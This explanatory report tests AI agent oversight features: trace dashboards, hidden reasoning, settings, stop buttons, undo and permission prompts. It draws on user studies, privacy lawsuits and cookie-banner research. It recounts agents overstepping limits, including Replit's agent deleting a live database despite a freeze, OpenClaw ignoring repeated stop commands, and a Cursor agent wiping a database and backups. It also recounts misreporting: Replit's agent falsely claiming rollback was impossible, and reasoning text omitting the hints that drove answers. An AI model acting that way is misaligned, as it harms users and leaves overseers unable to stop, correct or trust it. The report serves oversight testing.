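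In one task, the agent had to write code to add up a member's charges, taking account of refunds and cancellations. Its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and neither might testing a cancelled charge, though that was a sensible check. Someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the error at once, because the total should have been zero.

The researchers traced how far people got with each defect:

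- In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the compulsory check.
- In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task.
- In 35, this produced evidence that could expose the defect.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26, they fixed the defect. They fixed two more by inspecting and editing the code directly.

The biggest loss was between the first two steps. In 23 cases people made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own work. A dashboard that encouraged more of these checks would increase activity without increasing the catch rate. One that displayed "refunds: not tested" might do better, though the study didn't try this.

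Time spent on a task was a better sign of careful review than typing or mouse activity. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They went without typing for 62% of the time when they succeeded and 43% when they failed, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Keystroke rates and mouse movement did not distinguish successes from failures.

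People improved with practice or feedback. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They made additional checks about as often as before but aimed them better. Their confidence hardly changed. Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

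This study compared types of defect rather than displays, so it can't show whether a particular dashboard helps. It is more useful for diagnosing why a display failed a planted-fault test, because the same sequence of steps can show whether people never looked in the right place or looked and misunderstood what they saw.

### "Read 3 files"

In early 2026, Anthropic and its customers argued publicly over how much of a trace Claude Code should show. Claude Code is a coding agent that many developers run in a terminal, a plain text window, and it used to name each file as it read it. Sawers (2026), in *Claude Code hid file-access data*, reports that version 2.1.20 replaced these names with a file count and moved the details behind a keyboard shortcut. Anthropic (2026) released this version on 27 January, and its release notes mention the collapsed lines only to record that "Reading" now changes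 to "Read" when the agent finishes.

A developer calling himself Yoshi complained in a blog post, and the argument spread to the forum Hacker News, where Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, replied as bcherny. He said early versions of the agent could work alone for less than 30 seconds, while newer ones often ran for minutes, hours or days. The output could overwhelm users, and some terminals were slow to display it. Anthropic's staff had tried the condensed version for over a month, and he said most users preferred it.

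The objections were largely about catching mistakes early. One technology chief said that files containing the word "payment" or "onboarding" could belong to different parts of a business. He wanted to see the file names in the first few seconds, confirm that the agent was looking in the right place, and move on to something else. Another user had often interrupted the agent after seeing which files it was reading. Others asked what use it was to know only that the agent had read four files.

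"Read 3 files" appears whether the agent has opened the right three files or the wrong three, so it can't help anyone tell which happened. Before running an experiment, a buyer can check any dashboard by asking whether each line would look different if the agent had made a mistake. "Searching for flights" would look the same, but "Searching for flights on 14 May" would look different if the agent had the wrong date.

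Cherny's concern about length was also reasonable, since the Magentic-UI participants missed errors in a detailed trace. But neither side offered catch rates, so it remained unclear which display leads people to find more errors.

Anthropic restored the file names in stages. It first changed "verbose mode", a setting for more detailed output, to show file paths without everything else. Many users didn't realise that the mode had changed, and Cherny conceded that the team should probably have renamed it. On 17 February, three weeks after the original change, Anthropic also began showing the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line while the agent was working.

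That helps people who are watching, but not people who come back later. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, the description of a user-made patch, explains that the names disappear once the row collapses. The patch shows them in brackets after the count. The page links to the original complaint, issue 21151 in Claude Code's public GitHub repository, which had 184 reactions when the page was written. Another developer built claude-devtools, a separate viewer that reconstructs the details from logs stored on the user's computer.

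The user report *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, posted on the forum for the competing coding tool Cursor, describes the same loss of file names after reading finished.

Claude Code's customers were unusually well placed to object because they could recognize a wrong file, noticed the change at once and could build replacements themselves. A traveller whose agent stopped showing the dates it had searched might never notice.

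### Hidden reasoning

The same question applies to a model's reasoning, the text it produces while working out what to do. Vendors increasingly show users only a summary of this text, or none of it. OpenAI has withheld the raw version since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, citing user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons. Google replaced raw reasoning with summaries in its Gemini products in 2025.

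Anthropic's *Week 14* (2026), a digest of changes to Claude Code between 30 March and 3 April, records that thinking summaries were turned off by default in interactive sessions. Users can restore them with a setting. Posting again as bcherny, Cherny explained that most people don't look at the thinking and that omitting the summaries reduces delay. He added that the change affected only the interface, not the thinking itself.

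The text can be useful to some people even if most ignore it. One Hacker News user often saw the model write that it needed to look at several things to understand a problem, and then fail to look at them. The user lost this cue to interrupt when the text disappeared. A default also matters more than a setting that people have to discover, particularly for new users who don't know what they are missing.

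On the other hand, visible reasoning can reassure people falsely. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the figures for current ones may be quite different. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that visible reasoning makes an agent easier to oversee, and can easily test the agent with its reasoning shown and with it hidden.

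### Running the test

An employer choosing a travel agent could run a planted-fault test on its dashboard as follows.

1. Collect finished runs of the agent on ordinary trips and plant an error in about half of them. Choose errors that would cost money or cause trouble, such as a wrong date, an estimated price presented as a real one, or a hotel in the wrong town. In a few runs, make the trace itself wrong, as it was about the fries.
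2. Leave the other runs correct. Otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score.
3. Prepare one version that shows only the final booking and another that adds the dashboard. The final Magentic-UI study compared two displays, so it can't reveal whether either was better than the bare answer.
4. Assign people and versions at random, making sure that each run appears equally often in each version. The silent-defect study shows why this matters: participants fixed 75% of the defects in its easiest task and 8% in its hardest.
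5. Ask people to review the bookings as they would at work, with the time they would normally have. Don't tell them how many errors there are.
6. For each booking, record whether they accept it, what they think is wrong, how long they take and how confident they are. Do this before revealing the answer. Someone who rejects a booking because of the hotel hasn't caught a wrong flight date.

If the dashboard is meant to help people intervene during a run, the employer should also replay some traces at normal speed and record whether reviewers spot the problem before the agent pays.

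If the catch rate rises but people also reject many more correct bookings, the dashboard may only have made them more suspicious. With a cosmetic dashboard, the catch rate would stay flat and people would be more confident in the faulty bookings they accept, which is the Magentic-UI pattern. Speed is harder to interpret, because people may finish sooner if they find the relevant detail quickly or if they see a row of green ticks and stop looking.

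Small tests can easily mislead. In the final Magentic-UI study, people caught 13 of 24 errors with each display, which is compatible with a true difference of roughly 28 percentage points in either direction. The study's clearest result, the rise in confidence when people missed errors, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero, and the interval for the time saved in finding errors includes zero. These studies are good reasons to test a dashboard, but they can't show how large the effects will be elsewhere, particularly since the participants were technology workers and programmers.

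How many people an employer needs depends on the size of the improvement it hopes to detect. If a dashboard raised the catch rate from 10% to 60%, about 20 people per version, each reviewing one planted error, would probably be enough. Reliably distinguishing 50% from 65% would take about 170 judgments of planted errors per version. Fifty people per version, each reviewing four errors, could supply 200, which leaves some allowance for one person's judgments tending to resemble each other.

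Any such test will probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because errors are much rarer in ordinary work than in the test. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a particular kind of object missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An employer that has already bought the agent can get a more realistic figure by occasionally adding a faulty booking to the normal review queue, with the payment step disconnected.

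## Checking whether settings and stop buttons work

A traveller who spots a wrong date in a trace still has to act on it, usually by pressing stop or changing a setting. Either control can appear to work while the system carries on as before. Privacy settings have the longest record of this problem, and lawsuits have made much of that record public.

### Google's location switch

Google told users on a support page that with a setting called Location History off, "the places you go are no longer stored". K. Shankari, a graduate researcher at UC Berkeley who studied commuting, had turned it off, but her Android phone still prompted her to rate a shopping trip to Kohl's. She wrote a blog post about it, and the Associated Press investigated. Its 2018 report, which ran on CBS News as *Google Tracks Your Movements -- Like It Or Not*, found that some Google apps still saved time-stamped locations,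 including when a user opened Maps or searched for "chocolate chip cookies". A Princeton researcher confirmed the finding on several Android phones.

The Location History switch did stop Google from adding to a map of the user's daily travels. Google kept other location records under a different setting, Web & App Activity, which was on by default and didn't mention location in its name. The company told the Associated Press that its descriptions were clear. Anyone who paused Location History on the account web page did see a notice that other services might save some location data. The iPhone notice was less helpful. It said that Google's apps would be unable to store location data "in Location History", which was true, but the apps still stored it elsewhere.

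In November 2022 Google agreed to pay 40 US states $391.5 million to settle location-tracking charges. State officials said the Associated Press story had prompted their investigation (Collins, 2022, *Google settles charges of user location-tracking for $391.5 million*). Google's advertising revenue in the year before the story was $95.4 billion, so the settlement equaled about a day and a half of that revenue. The company said it had dropped the practices years earlier (Bloomberg Law, 2022, *Google to Pay $391 Million Over 'Crafty' Location Tracking*). It also paid in other cases, including $1.375 billion to Texas in 2025 over several privacy claims, including one about location.

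### The other switch

In 2018 Google told people who wanted no location records to also turn off Web & App Activity. *Rodriguez v. Google*, a class action filed in 2020, concerned that setting and a supplementary one beneath it. The plaintiffs said Google had told users that turning off Web & App Activity would stop the company from collecting data about what they did in other companies' apps. Google kept collecting the data in anonymised form through Google Analytics for Firebase, code that app makers build into their products to measure how people use them.

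A user could hardly have noticed this the way Shankari noticed the Kohl's prompt. Google did not tie the data to the user's account, so it presumably never appeared on the My Activity page. The details came out only through a lawsuit. At trial, the plaintiffs' lawyer said that internal communications and surveys showed users were being misled.

In September 2025 a jury in San Francisco awarded the users $425.7 million. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* (2025), they had asked for $31 billion, and the award was about $4 for each of 98 million people. Google's lawyer had argued that anyone who flipped the switch saw an "Are you sure?" screen that linked to information about what the company still collected. The jury's foreperson said afterwards that the average user is probably "a skimmer".

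The plaintiffs then asked for another $2.36 billion, their estimate of Google's profits from the data, and for an order to stop the collection. The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused both in January 2026, in its *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026). Judge Richard Seeborg reasoned that collecting the data was not illegal in itself. Google had broken the law by misdescribing what it collected, and it had changed the description since the trial. Google now warns on its settings page that it can collect data not associated with an account "regardless of these settings", and Seeborg wrote that "the user has no say" in whether it does.

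This remedy will disappoint anyone who wanted the switch to work, because it makes the label more accurate without extending what the switch controls. Seeborg described the change as "relatively costless" for Google. A vendor whose stop button fails to stop some of an agent's work could fix its legal problem in the same way, by adding a sentence to the help page.

In August 2026 Seeborg rejected Google's request for judgment in its favour and the plaintiffs' request for a new trial, MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026) reports. He also awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $146.8 million, according to Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*, which would leave each user less than $3. Google filed a notice of appeal in September, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026), so it may end up paying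 less or nothing. The verdict equals roughly 11 hours of revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which took in about $350 billion in 2024. It may be fairer to compare the verdict with the plaintiffs' profit estimate, though Seeborg found that estimate poorly supported. The verdict is 18% of the estimate.

### Facebook's "Friends" setting

Facebook let people restrict their posts and profile details to "Friends". The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges that Facebook also shared this information with the makers of any apps those friends used. To prevent that, people had to find a separate setting, "Apps others use", at the bottom of a page about apps. People who used no apps had no obvious reason to open that page, and very few people changed the setting.

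The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had objected to the same thing years before, and a 2012 order prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting how far people could control their information. Around that time Facebook added a warning about apps to its main privacy page, but removed it about four months after the order took effect. In April 2014 it announced an end to the sharing, but existing apps kept their access for another year. More than two dozen favoured developers kept theirs longer, a few until June 2018. The complaint also describes a 2013 plan to cut off apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while asking bigger spenders only to confirm that they needed the data. Facebook settled, so these allegations never went to trial.

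*Facebook $5 Billion U.S. Privacy Settlement Approved by FTC* (McLaughlin and Stoller, 2019) reports that the investigation began in March 2018, after news that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data from a researcher who had made a personality quiz app. The FTC (2019) announced a penalty of $5 billion, which was 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion, or about a month's worth. That is a far larger share than Google has paid in either case above, partly because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind but can seek penalties when a company breaks an existing order.

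### Testing a setting

In all three cases, the switch controlled one route while the data traveled by another. Inspecting the switch and confirming that it stayed off would not have revealed this. A buyer has to test whether what the setting is supposed to prevent still happens.

An agent may have several routes to the same information. Suppose an employee disconnects the Lisbon agent from their work calendar. The agent's browser may still be signed in to that calendar, and meeting invitations may still arrive in an inbox it can read. After turning off calendar access, the employee can add an invented appointment for Thursday at 15:10 and ask the agent to plan a trip that week. The appointment must be added after the setting is changed, because the agent might remember one it saw earlier. If the plan works around the appointment, the agent is still reading the calendar somehow. A plan that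 ignores the appointment proves less, so the employee can also ask the agent directly to find it and check the calendar provider's access records.

### What a stop has to do

A stop button can fail in the same way, by acting on one part of a system while the others keep going. Suppose the traveller presses stop while the agent is booking a hotel. A full stop has four jobs:

- **Halt the current step.** Stopping the language model does not recall a payment request that the agent has already sent to the hotel. Some steps are also dangerous to cut in half, such as moving files from one folder to another, so the software has to finish them or put things back as they were.
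- **Cancel whatever is waiting.** The agent may have queued a taxi booking, scheduled a task for tomorrow or started a sub-agent, a second agent that handles part of the job. Closing the main window may leave all of these running.
- **Withdraw credentials.** These are the passwords, tokens and signed-in sessions that let the agent act in somebody's account. Cancelling them at the airline or email provider can work even when the agent's own software ignores the stop, though some tokens stay valid until they expire.
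- **Report what has already taken effect.** The traveller needs to know that the agent bought the flight, that it didn't book the taxi, and that nobody yet knows about the hotel because the request went out and no answer came back. This report should come from the outside services' records, because the model's own account may be wrong.

A stop button that halts the current task but doesn't cancel queued ones will look fine in a sales demonstration, where the agent usually has only one task.

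### Three stops that came too late or did nothing

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public collections into 12 kinds of failure, which can overlap. Four of the 12 concern controls such as settings and stop buttons.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | Replit |
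| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late for anyone to prevent its effect | 60 | PocketOS |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Somebody tries to stop the agent or take over, and doesn't regain control | 42 | OpenClaw |
| No effective repair | Nobody can undo the action or put it right | 42 | Google Antigravity |

The collections include chatbots and voice assistants as well as agents, and cover only failures that became public, so the counts don't show how common each kind is. Still, 54 of the 60 cases without timely intervention involved systems working largely on their own, as one would expect.

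In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted his live database. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a typed prohibition against its other instructions. Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him it was impossible to roll the database back to an earlier version. He tried it, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could recover with a few clicks. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which protects live data much better than a typed instruction does.

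OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, watched it start deleting emails from her inbox in bulk. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going until she got to her computer and killed the program. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails. Yue said she had told the agent to check with her before acting, but it lost this instruction when it condensed a long history to fit within the model's limits. Her job is to make AI systems do what people want, so inexperience probably wasn't the problem.

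In the PocketOS case, nobody could have pressed a stop button in time. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor was doing a routine job on a test system when it deleted the company's live database and every backup stored with it in about nine seconds. It used an access token meant for managing web domains that also allowed it to delete live data. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and a backup kept elsewhere would have made it much less serious.

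People who did regain control in these incidents usually did so from outside the interface they used to give instructions, by using another device or asking an administrator. In Germany, police entered a flat and unplugged an Alexa speaker that was playing loud music at 2 a.m. while its owner was out. This suggests checking where a stop command goes. If it reaches the model as another message, the model may not follow it, but if it reaches the program that runs the model or the account the agent is using, stopping doesn't depend on the model.

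### Why undo is different

An agent can have a perfect stop button but no undo, because stopping it only prevents the next action. Wang and colleagues argue that undo can't be added to an interface afterwards, because whether an action can be undone depends on what it left intact.

A moved file is easy to put back, but a deleted one can be restored only if a copy survives. While clearing one project's temporary files, Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Even when an airline refunds a cancelled booking, replacing the flight means buying a new ticket, possibly at a higher fare.

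Some actions can't be reversed. Nobody can make a recipient forget an email, or take back a passport number from a website that has copied it. One of the incidents affected a gym member who had no connection with the agent or its user. While exploring the gym's booking system, the agent removed this member from a waiting list, then reported that it couldn't restore their place.

An "undo" button may cover much less than its name suggests. A coding tool that restores files to an earlier version may not restore a database the agent changed, and it won't recall emails the agent has sent. To check what undo covers, a buyer can perform each of the agent's most common actions in a test account, press undo, and compare the account with how it looked before.

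### Counting the actions that land

How much harm a stop button prevents depends on the agent's speed as well as on the button. In a hypothetical case, an agent starts permanently deleting the wrong emails, one every two seconds. The user takes 20 seconds from the first deletion to notice and press stop, and the agent takes another 5 seconds to halt, so it deletes 13 emails in total.

The number of actions an agent completes before it stops is (d + s) / i, rounded up, where d is the delay before the user presses stop, s is the time the stop takes, and i is the interval between actions. An instant stop would prevent only three of the 13 emails, while helping the user notice in 10 seconds would prevent five.

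A cap or a delay changes the result much more. A cap pauses the agent after a fixed number of irreversible actions until the user allows more. A delay holds each irreversible action for a while before it takes effect, as some email programs do with sent messages.

| Arrangement | Emails lost |
|---|---|
| Stop button only | 13 |
| Stop button that works instantly | 10 |
| User presses stop after 10 seconds | 8 |
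| Cap of 5 deletions | 5 |
| 15-second delay, with pending deletions shown | 5 |
| 30-second delay, with pending deletions shown | 0 |
| The same, but stop doesn't cancel pending deletions | 13 |
| 30-second delay, with pending deletions hidden | 13 |

A buyer could easily miss the problems in the last two rows. If the stop button halts the agent but doesn't clear its queue, the 13 deletions already waiting still go ahead, half a minute late. If the interface doesn't show pending deletions, the user notices nothing until the first email disappears at 30 seconds. They press stop at 50 seconds, the stop takes effect at 55, and by then 13 emails are gone. A delay is useful only if users can see the pending deletions and the stop button cancels them.

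Delays also do little for someone who isn't watching. Left alone for ten minutes, this agent would delete 300 emails with no limits and 285 with the 30-second delay, but still only 5 with the cap. But a cap on the number of actions doesn't help when one action can do all the damage, such as a command that deletes a database. A cap should therefore limit the effect, such as the number of records deleted or euros spent.

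Both measures can inconvenience users. With a cap of five, a user who wants to delete 400 emails would be interrupted 79 times, and people who face that many prompts may stop reading them. A 30-second delay on a flight purchase is trivial unless the last cheap seat sells in the meantime. Such friction makes vendors reluctant to add real controls, but they can reduce it by applying the cap and the delay only to irreversible actions.

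### Timing a real stop

A buyer can replace the invented figures with measured ones. To test the stop button, the buyer can set the agent to delete 500 numbered dummy emails in a test account, press stop partway through, and count what is left. The count should come from the email provider, not the agent's screen, and be repeated ten minutes later in case a sub-agent or scheduled task was still working. The buyer can then check whether the agent's credentials still open the account, and compare the agent's report of what it deleted with the emails that are missing.

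The test should cover the situations in which people will need the stop button, such as when they are on a phone, when the laptop is closed, and when several sub-agents are running. Yue's stop failed from her phone, so a test at a desk might have missed the problem. A single success is also weak evidence. Even if the stop works in 20 trials out of 20, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

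Measuring how long people take to notice a problem requires a separate test, with users who don't know that something will go wrong. This delay will probably be the longer of the two, and it is harder for a vendor to quote from its own engineering records.

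## What consent banners show about asking for permission

Unlike a setting or a stop button, a permission request interrupts the user and needs an answer. The best-studied example is the cookie banner. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some keep people logged in, while others let advertising companies recognise the same browser across sites. European sites have had to ask before using advertising cookies since well before companies sold AI agents, so researchers have had years to measure how people answer and whether sites follow those answers.

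### What the law requires and what sites wanted

Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, as amended in 2009, a site needs a visitor's consent before storing or reading anything on their device that isn't strictly necessary for the service they asked for. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, defines consent as freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and expressed through a clear action. Scrolling doesn't count, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2019 that leaving a pre-ticked box alone doesn't either. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and most regulators have concluded that refusing must be as easy as accepting.

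Many sites depend on advertising, and ads aimed at a known person usually sell for more, though researchers disagree about how much more. In 2019 Google estimated that publishers lost an average of 52% of their ad revenue without third-party cookies. The same year, Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti studied a large American media company and found that cookies raised its revenue per ad by only about 4%. Google had an interest in the larger figure, and the smaller one comes from a single company.

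The GDPR also created a market for what Bollinger, Kubicek and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection*, call "consent as a service". Companies such as OneTrust, Cookiebot and Quantcast supply ready-made banners that collect a visitor's answer, store it and pass it on to advertisers. In April 2018 the advertising trade body IAB Europe published a common format for these answers, and by October 2019, 117 consent-tool companies and 550 advertisers had registered to use it (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019, *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*). Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, followed 11,364 European sites through archived copies and found that the share using a consent tool rose from 12% in 2018 to 40% in 2024.

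Websites buy these tools, while visitors only respond to the banners. Dimova and colleagues note that some providers offer "consent optimization" and let customers test layouts against each other, and they suspect that a provider whose banners win more acceptances has a competitive edge.

### When the design decides the answer

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested different banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. In one experiment, some visitors saw a list of purposes, such as analytics and marketing, with a box beside each. Of the people who responded, 0.16% accepted everything when the boxes started empty, compared with 83.55% when they started ticked. The site showed the designs in rotation, so the ticks almost certainly caused the difference.

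Neither figure measures how many people wanted tracking, since most people submitted the boxes as they found them. When the banner had two equally prominent buttons, more people accepted than declined. The site could have produced a majority for either answer without changing the question. The effect may be unusually strong here, because most visitors left within ten seconds. But the pattern was similar in Cookiebot's records from 2,000 sites, where 5.6% accepted when the boxes started empty and 98.8% accepted when they started ticked.

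*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 of the UK's 10,000 most-visited sites, all using one of five leading consent tools. It set three minimum conditions: the visitor has to do something to consent, refusing everything takes no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box starts ticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no button for refusing everything, and 16.8% treated arriving at the site as consent.

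The same researchers gave 40 people in the United States, mostly students, a browser extension that added mock consent banners to the websites they normally visited. Removing "reject all" from the banner's first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points.

Suppose a site gets 10 million visits a month and earns one cent from each untracked visit. A 23-point rise in the consent rate would give it 2.3 million more tracked visits. These would add about $25,000 to its monthly revenue on Google's estimate of what tracking is worth, or about $900 on the lower estimate. Hiding a button costs almost nothing, so even $900 a month is a reason to do it.

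A tester can check whether a permission screen steers people by asking the same question with different designs. On the screen that connects the Lisbon agent to an employee's accounts, for example, an employer could preselect every calendar for half the staff and none for the rest. If nearly everyone in both groups keeps the default, the design is determining their choices.

### When people do not read the question

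The median visitor in the German study answered a simple banner in 4 to 5 seconds and a list of checkboxes in 7 to 8. Of the 61 survey respondents who had clicked on a banner, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them. Some people also misunderstood what they were deciding. When Utz and colleagues asked respondents what would happen if they declined, 28 of 94 expected to lose access to the site, and another 12 expected the site to behave as if they had accepted. Few visitors took the survey, so these shares are rough.

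Reading all the information behind a consent banner was hardly practical. British sites that listed the companies receiving data named a median of 315. Sites that described these companies used nearly 8,000 words on average, which Nouwens and colleagues estimated would take 32 minutes to read. In their experiment, participants stayed on the banner's first page in 93% of interactions, and they selected particular purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers.

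People may also overestimate how carefully they choose. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2024 Bitkom Research survey in which 33% of about 1,000 internet users said they customise their cookie choices. The experiment's figure is far lower, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the experiment counted answers rather than people.

Speed alone doesn't prove that somebody failed to read, because a familiar request takes only a moment to recognise. A better check is to keep the design the same and change the question. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join an invented social network whose terms demanded their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed clauses of this kind. An employer could add "medical records" to the list of things the travel agent wants to access. If staff grant this as readily as they grant access to the calendar, they probably aren't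 reading the list. (Prompts to approve a single action need a different test, because the right answer changes each time.)

### When the answer changes nothing

A site can also ask fairly, get a considered refusal and track the visitor anyway. Matte and colleagues visited 1,426 sites that used IAB Europe's format for storing consent, which allowed them to decode the stored answers. 141 sites recorded consent before anyone had clicked on the banner. The researchers then refused consent by hand on 508 sites, and 27 of these still recorded full acceptance. A few sites stored the false consent in a shared cookie that other sites could read.

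On these figures, only about one site in 20 turned a refusal into full acceptance. Bollinger and colleagues found a much bigger problem by also checking what sites did after recording the answer. On 9,446 sites with Cookiebot banners, their software refused all optional cookies and confirmed that Cookiebot had recorded the refusal. Other parts of the site often didn't act on it, and 66.4% of the sites still set at least one cookie of a kind the software had refused, judging by the sites' own labels.

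Of the 29,398 sites in the full sample, 82.5% set at least one cookie that the consent banner didn't list, so visitors couldn't refuse it. Bollinger and colleagues think these omissions usually come from neglect rather than malice.

*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) examined about 97,000 popular sites, regardless of which consent tool they used. An estimated 65.4% of the sites that let users refuse data collection still collected data after a refusal. The more popular sites were more likely to have a reject button but also more likely to ignore it, so the button was not a reliable sign that a site would honor a refusal.

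A tester can check whether a refusal works by refusing something and then looking for it from outside the system. Repeating the check without answering is also useful, because many sites start tracking before the visitor answers. Matte and colleagues counted an average of 23 tracking requests per site before answering the banner, 29 after refusing and 40 after accepting. Refusing led to less tracking than accepting, but more than not answering. An employer can test the travel agent by refusing it calendar access and then planting an invented appointment to see whether the agent uses it, as with the setting tested earlier.

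### What fines and complaints changed

On 31 December 2021 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Google's fine equalled about six hours of its parent company's revenue that year. But CNIL also threatened a further €100,000 for each day of delay, and Google redesigned its banner across the EU.

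Other French sites followed. Dimova and colleagues, one of whom works at CNIL, report that 16% more sites complied by March 2022 and another 22% by September. They saw no similar jump after CNIL issued its recommendations in 2020, or when the grace period for following them ended in March 2021.

Complaints seem to have worked too. In May 2021 the Austrian privacy group noyb began a campaign against 500 sites that used OneTrust. The share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% that March to 47% at the end of 2022. Dimova and colleagues credit the site owners with the improvement because noyb contacted the sites directly. They found little sign that the consent-tool companies had pushed their customers to comply.

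Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), however, studied 254,148 sites in 31 countries for *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* and found little evidence that guidance or fines had affected compliance. Comparisons between countries do look inconclusive. In the archive study, Slovakia reached 43% with no recorded cookie cases, while Sweden reached only 27% with nine. But such comparisons can easily miss the effects a fine in one country has in others, as with Google's redesign. The timing of the changes in France seems to be better evidence that fines work.

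Estimates of overall compliance vary widely, partly because the studies set different requirements:

| Study | Sites | What the banner needed | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues, 2020 | 680 in the UK, using five consent tools | Active consent, equally easy refusal, no pre-ticked boxes | 11.8% |
| Bouhoula and colleagues, 2024 | Popular sites with a banner, from a list of about 97,000 | Some way to refuse | 43.3% |
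| Nouwens and colleagues, 2025 | 254,148 in 31 countries | Minimal legal conditions, including a reject option | 15% |
| Dimova and colleagues, 2026 | 2,479 that had a banner from 2018 to 2024 | Both accept and reject options | 30.7% |

In the last of these studies, the share was only 2.9% in 2018. The later figure is a real improvement, but most of the banners still fell short after six years. Replaying archived pages also captured only about half of the banners that a manual check found.

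All four figures describe what a visitor can see. Regulators have increasingly also checked whether sites obey the visitor's choice. In September 2025 CNIL fined Google another €325 million, over advertisements in Gmail and cookies set when people created accounts. It also fined the fashion retailer Shein €150 million. CNIL had found that Shein set cookies before visitors answered the banner and kept setting them after they clicked "refuse all". *Are Swedish Companies Respecting Your Choice to Reject Tracking?* (2026) cites the Shein case as evidence that sites must now honour a refusal.

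In California, by contrast, companies may generally sell or share an adult's data until that person opts out, so the law depends on opt-out tools that work. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because opting out took two steps and opting back in took one. In May it fined the clothing company Todd Snyder $345,178 because, for 40 days, the company's banner disappeared before people could use it to opt out. The agency rejected the excuse that another company supplied the tool. In July the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after the state's attorney general alleged that it kept sharing data with advertisers about readers who had opted out.

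Enforcement has therefore made the option to refuse easier to find, at least on a sizeable minority of European sites. It is much less clear whether sites now obey refusals more often, because the studies that tested this used different methods and sites.

### Asking once, in the browser

Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, lets people opt out once through a browser setting, which sends every site a request not to sell or share their data. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed because sites were free to ignore it. California treats Global Privacy Control as a valid opt-out, and the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle allegations that included ignoring the signal. From January 2027, California will require browsers to offer such a signal.

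With this approach, sites no longer design the question and people no longer have to read hundreds of banners, but a site can still ignore their choice. Bollinger and colleagues built a browser extension, CookieBlock, that deletes unwanted cookies itself. In a trial on 100 sites, it removed about 90% of the privacy-invasive cookies and caused substantial problems on seven sites, mostly by logging people out. An employer gets similar protection by withholding an account's password from an agent instead of telling the agent not to use the account.

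In November 2025 the European Commission proposed reducing the number of banners through a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Sites would have to offer refusal in one click, wait six months before asking again and accept choices sent automatically by the browser. Media companies would be exempt from the browser rule. Dimova and colleagues favour a binding browser signal because it would leave less room for manipulative designs.

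*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) found that popular sites without a consent banner averaged 9.6 connections to trackers, compared with 7.6 for sites with one, so fewer banners would not necessarily mean less tracking. Similarly, an agent that rarely asks permission may be well designed, or it may be acting without permission.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

A vendor could fairly object that consent banners are a poor guide to agents. Websites wanted data, so even a mistaken yes served them. People who use an agent want it to catch errors, and the vendor gains little and may lose a customer when a traveller approves a flight on the wrong day. This is a good reason not to expect 83% of travellers to accept a bad booking just because a button is already highlighted.

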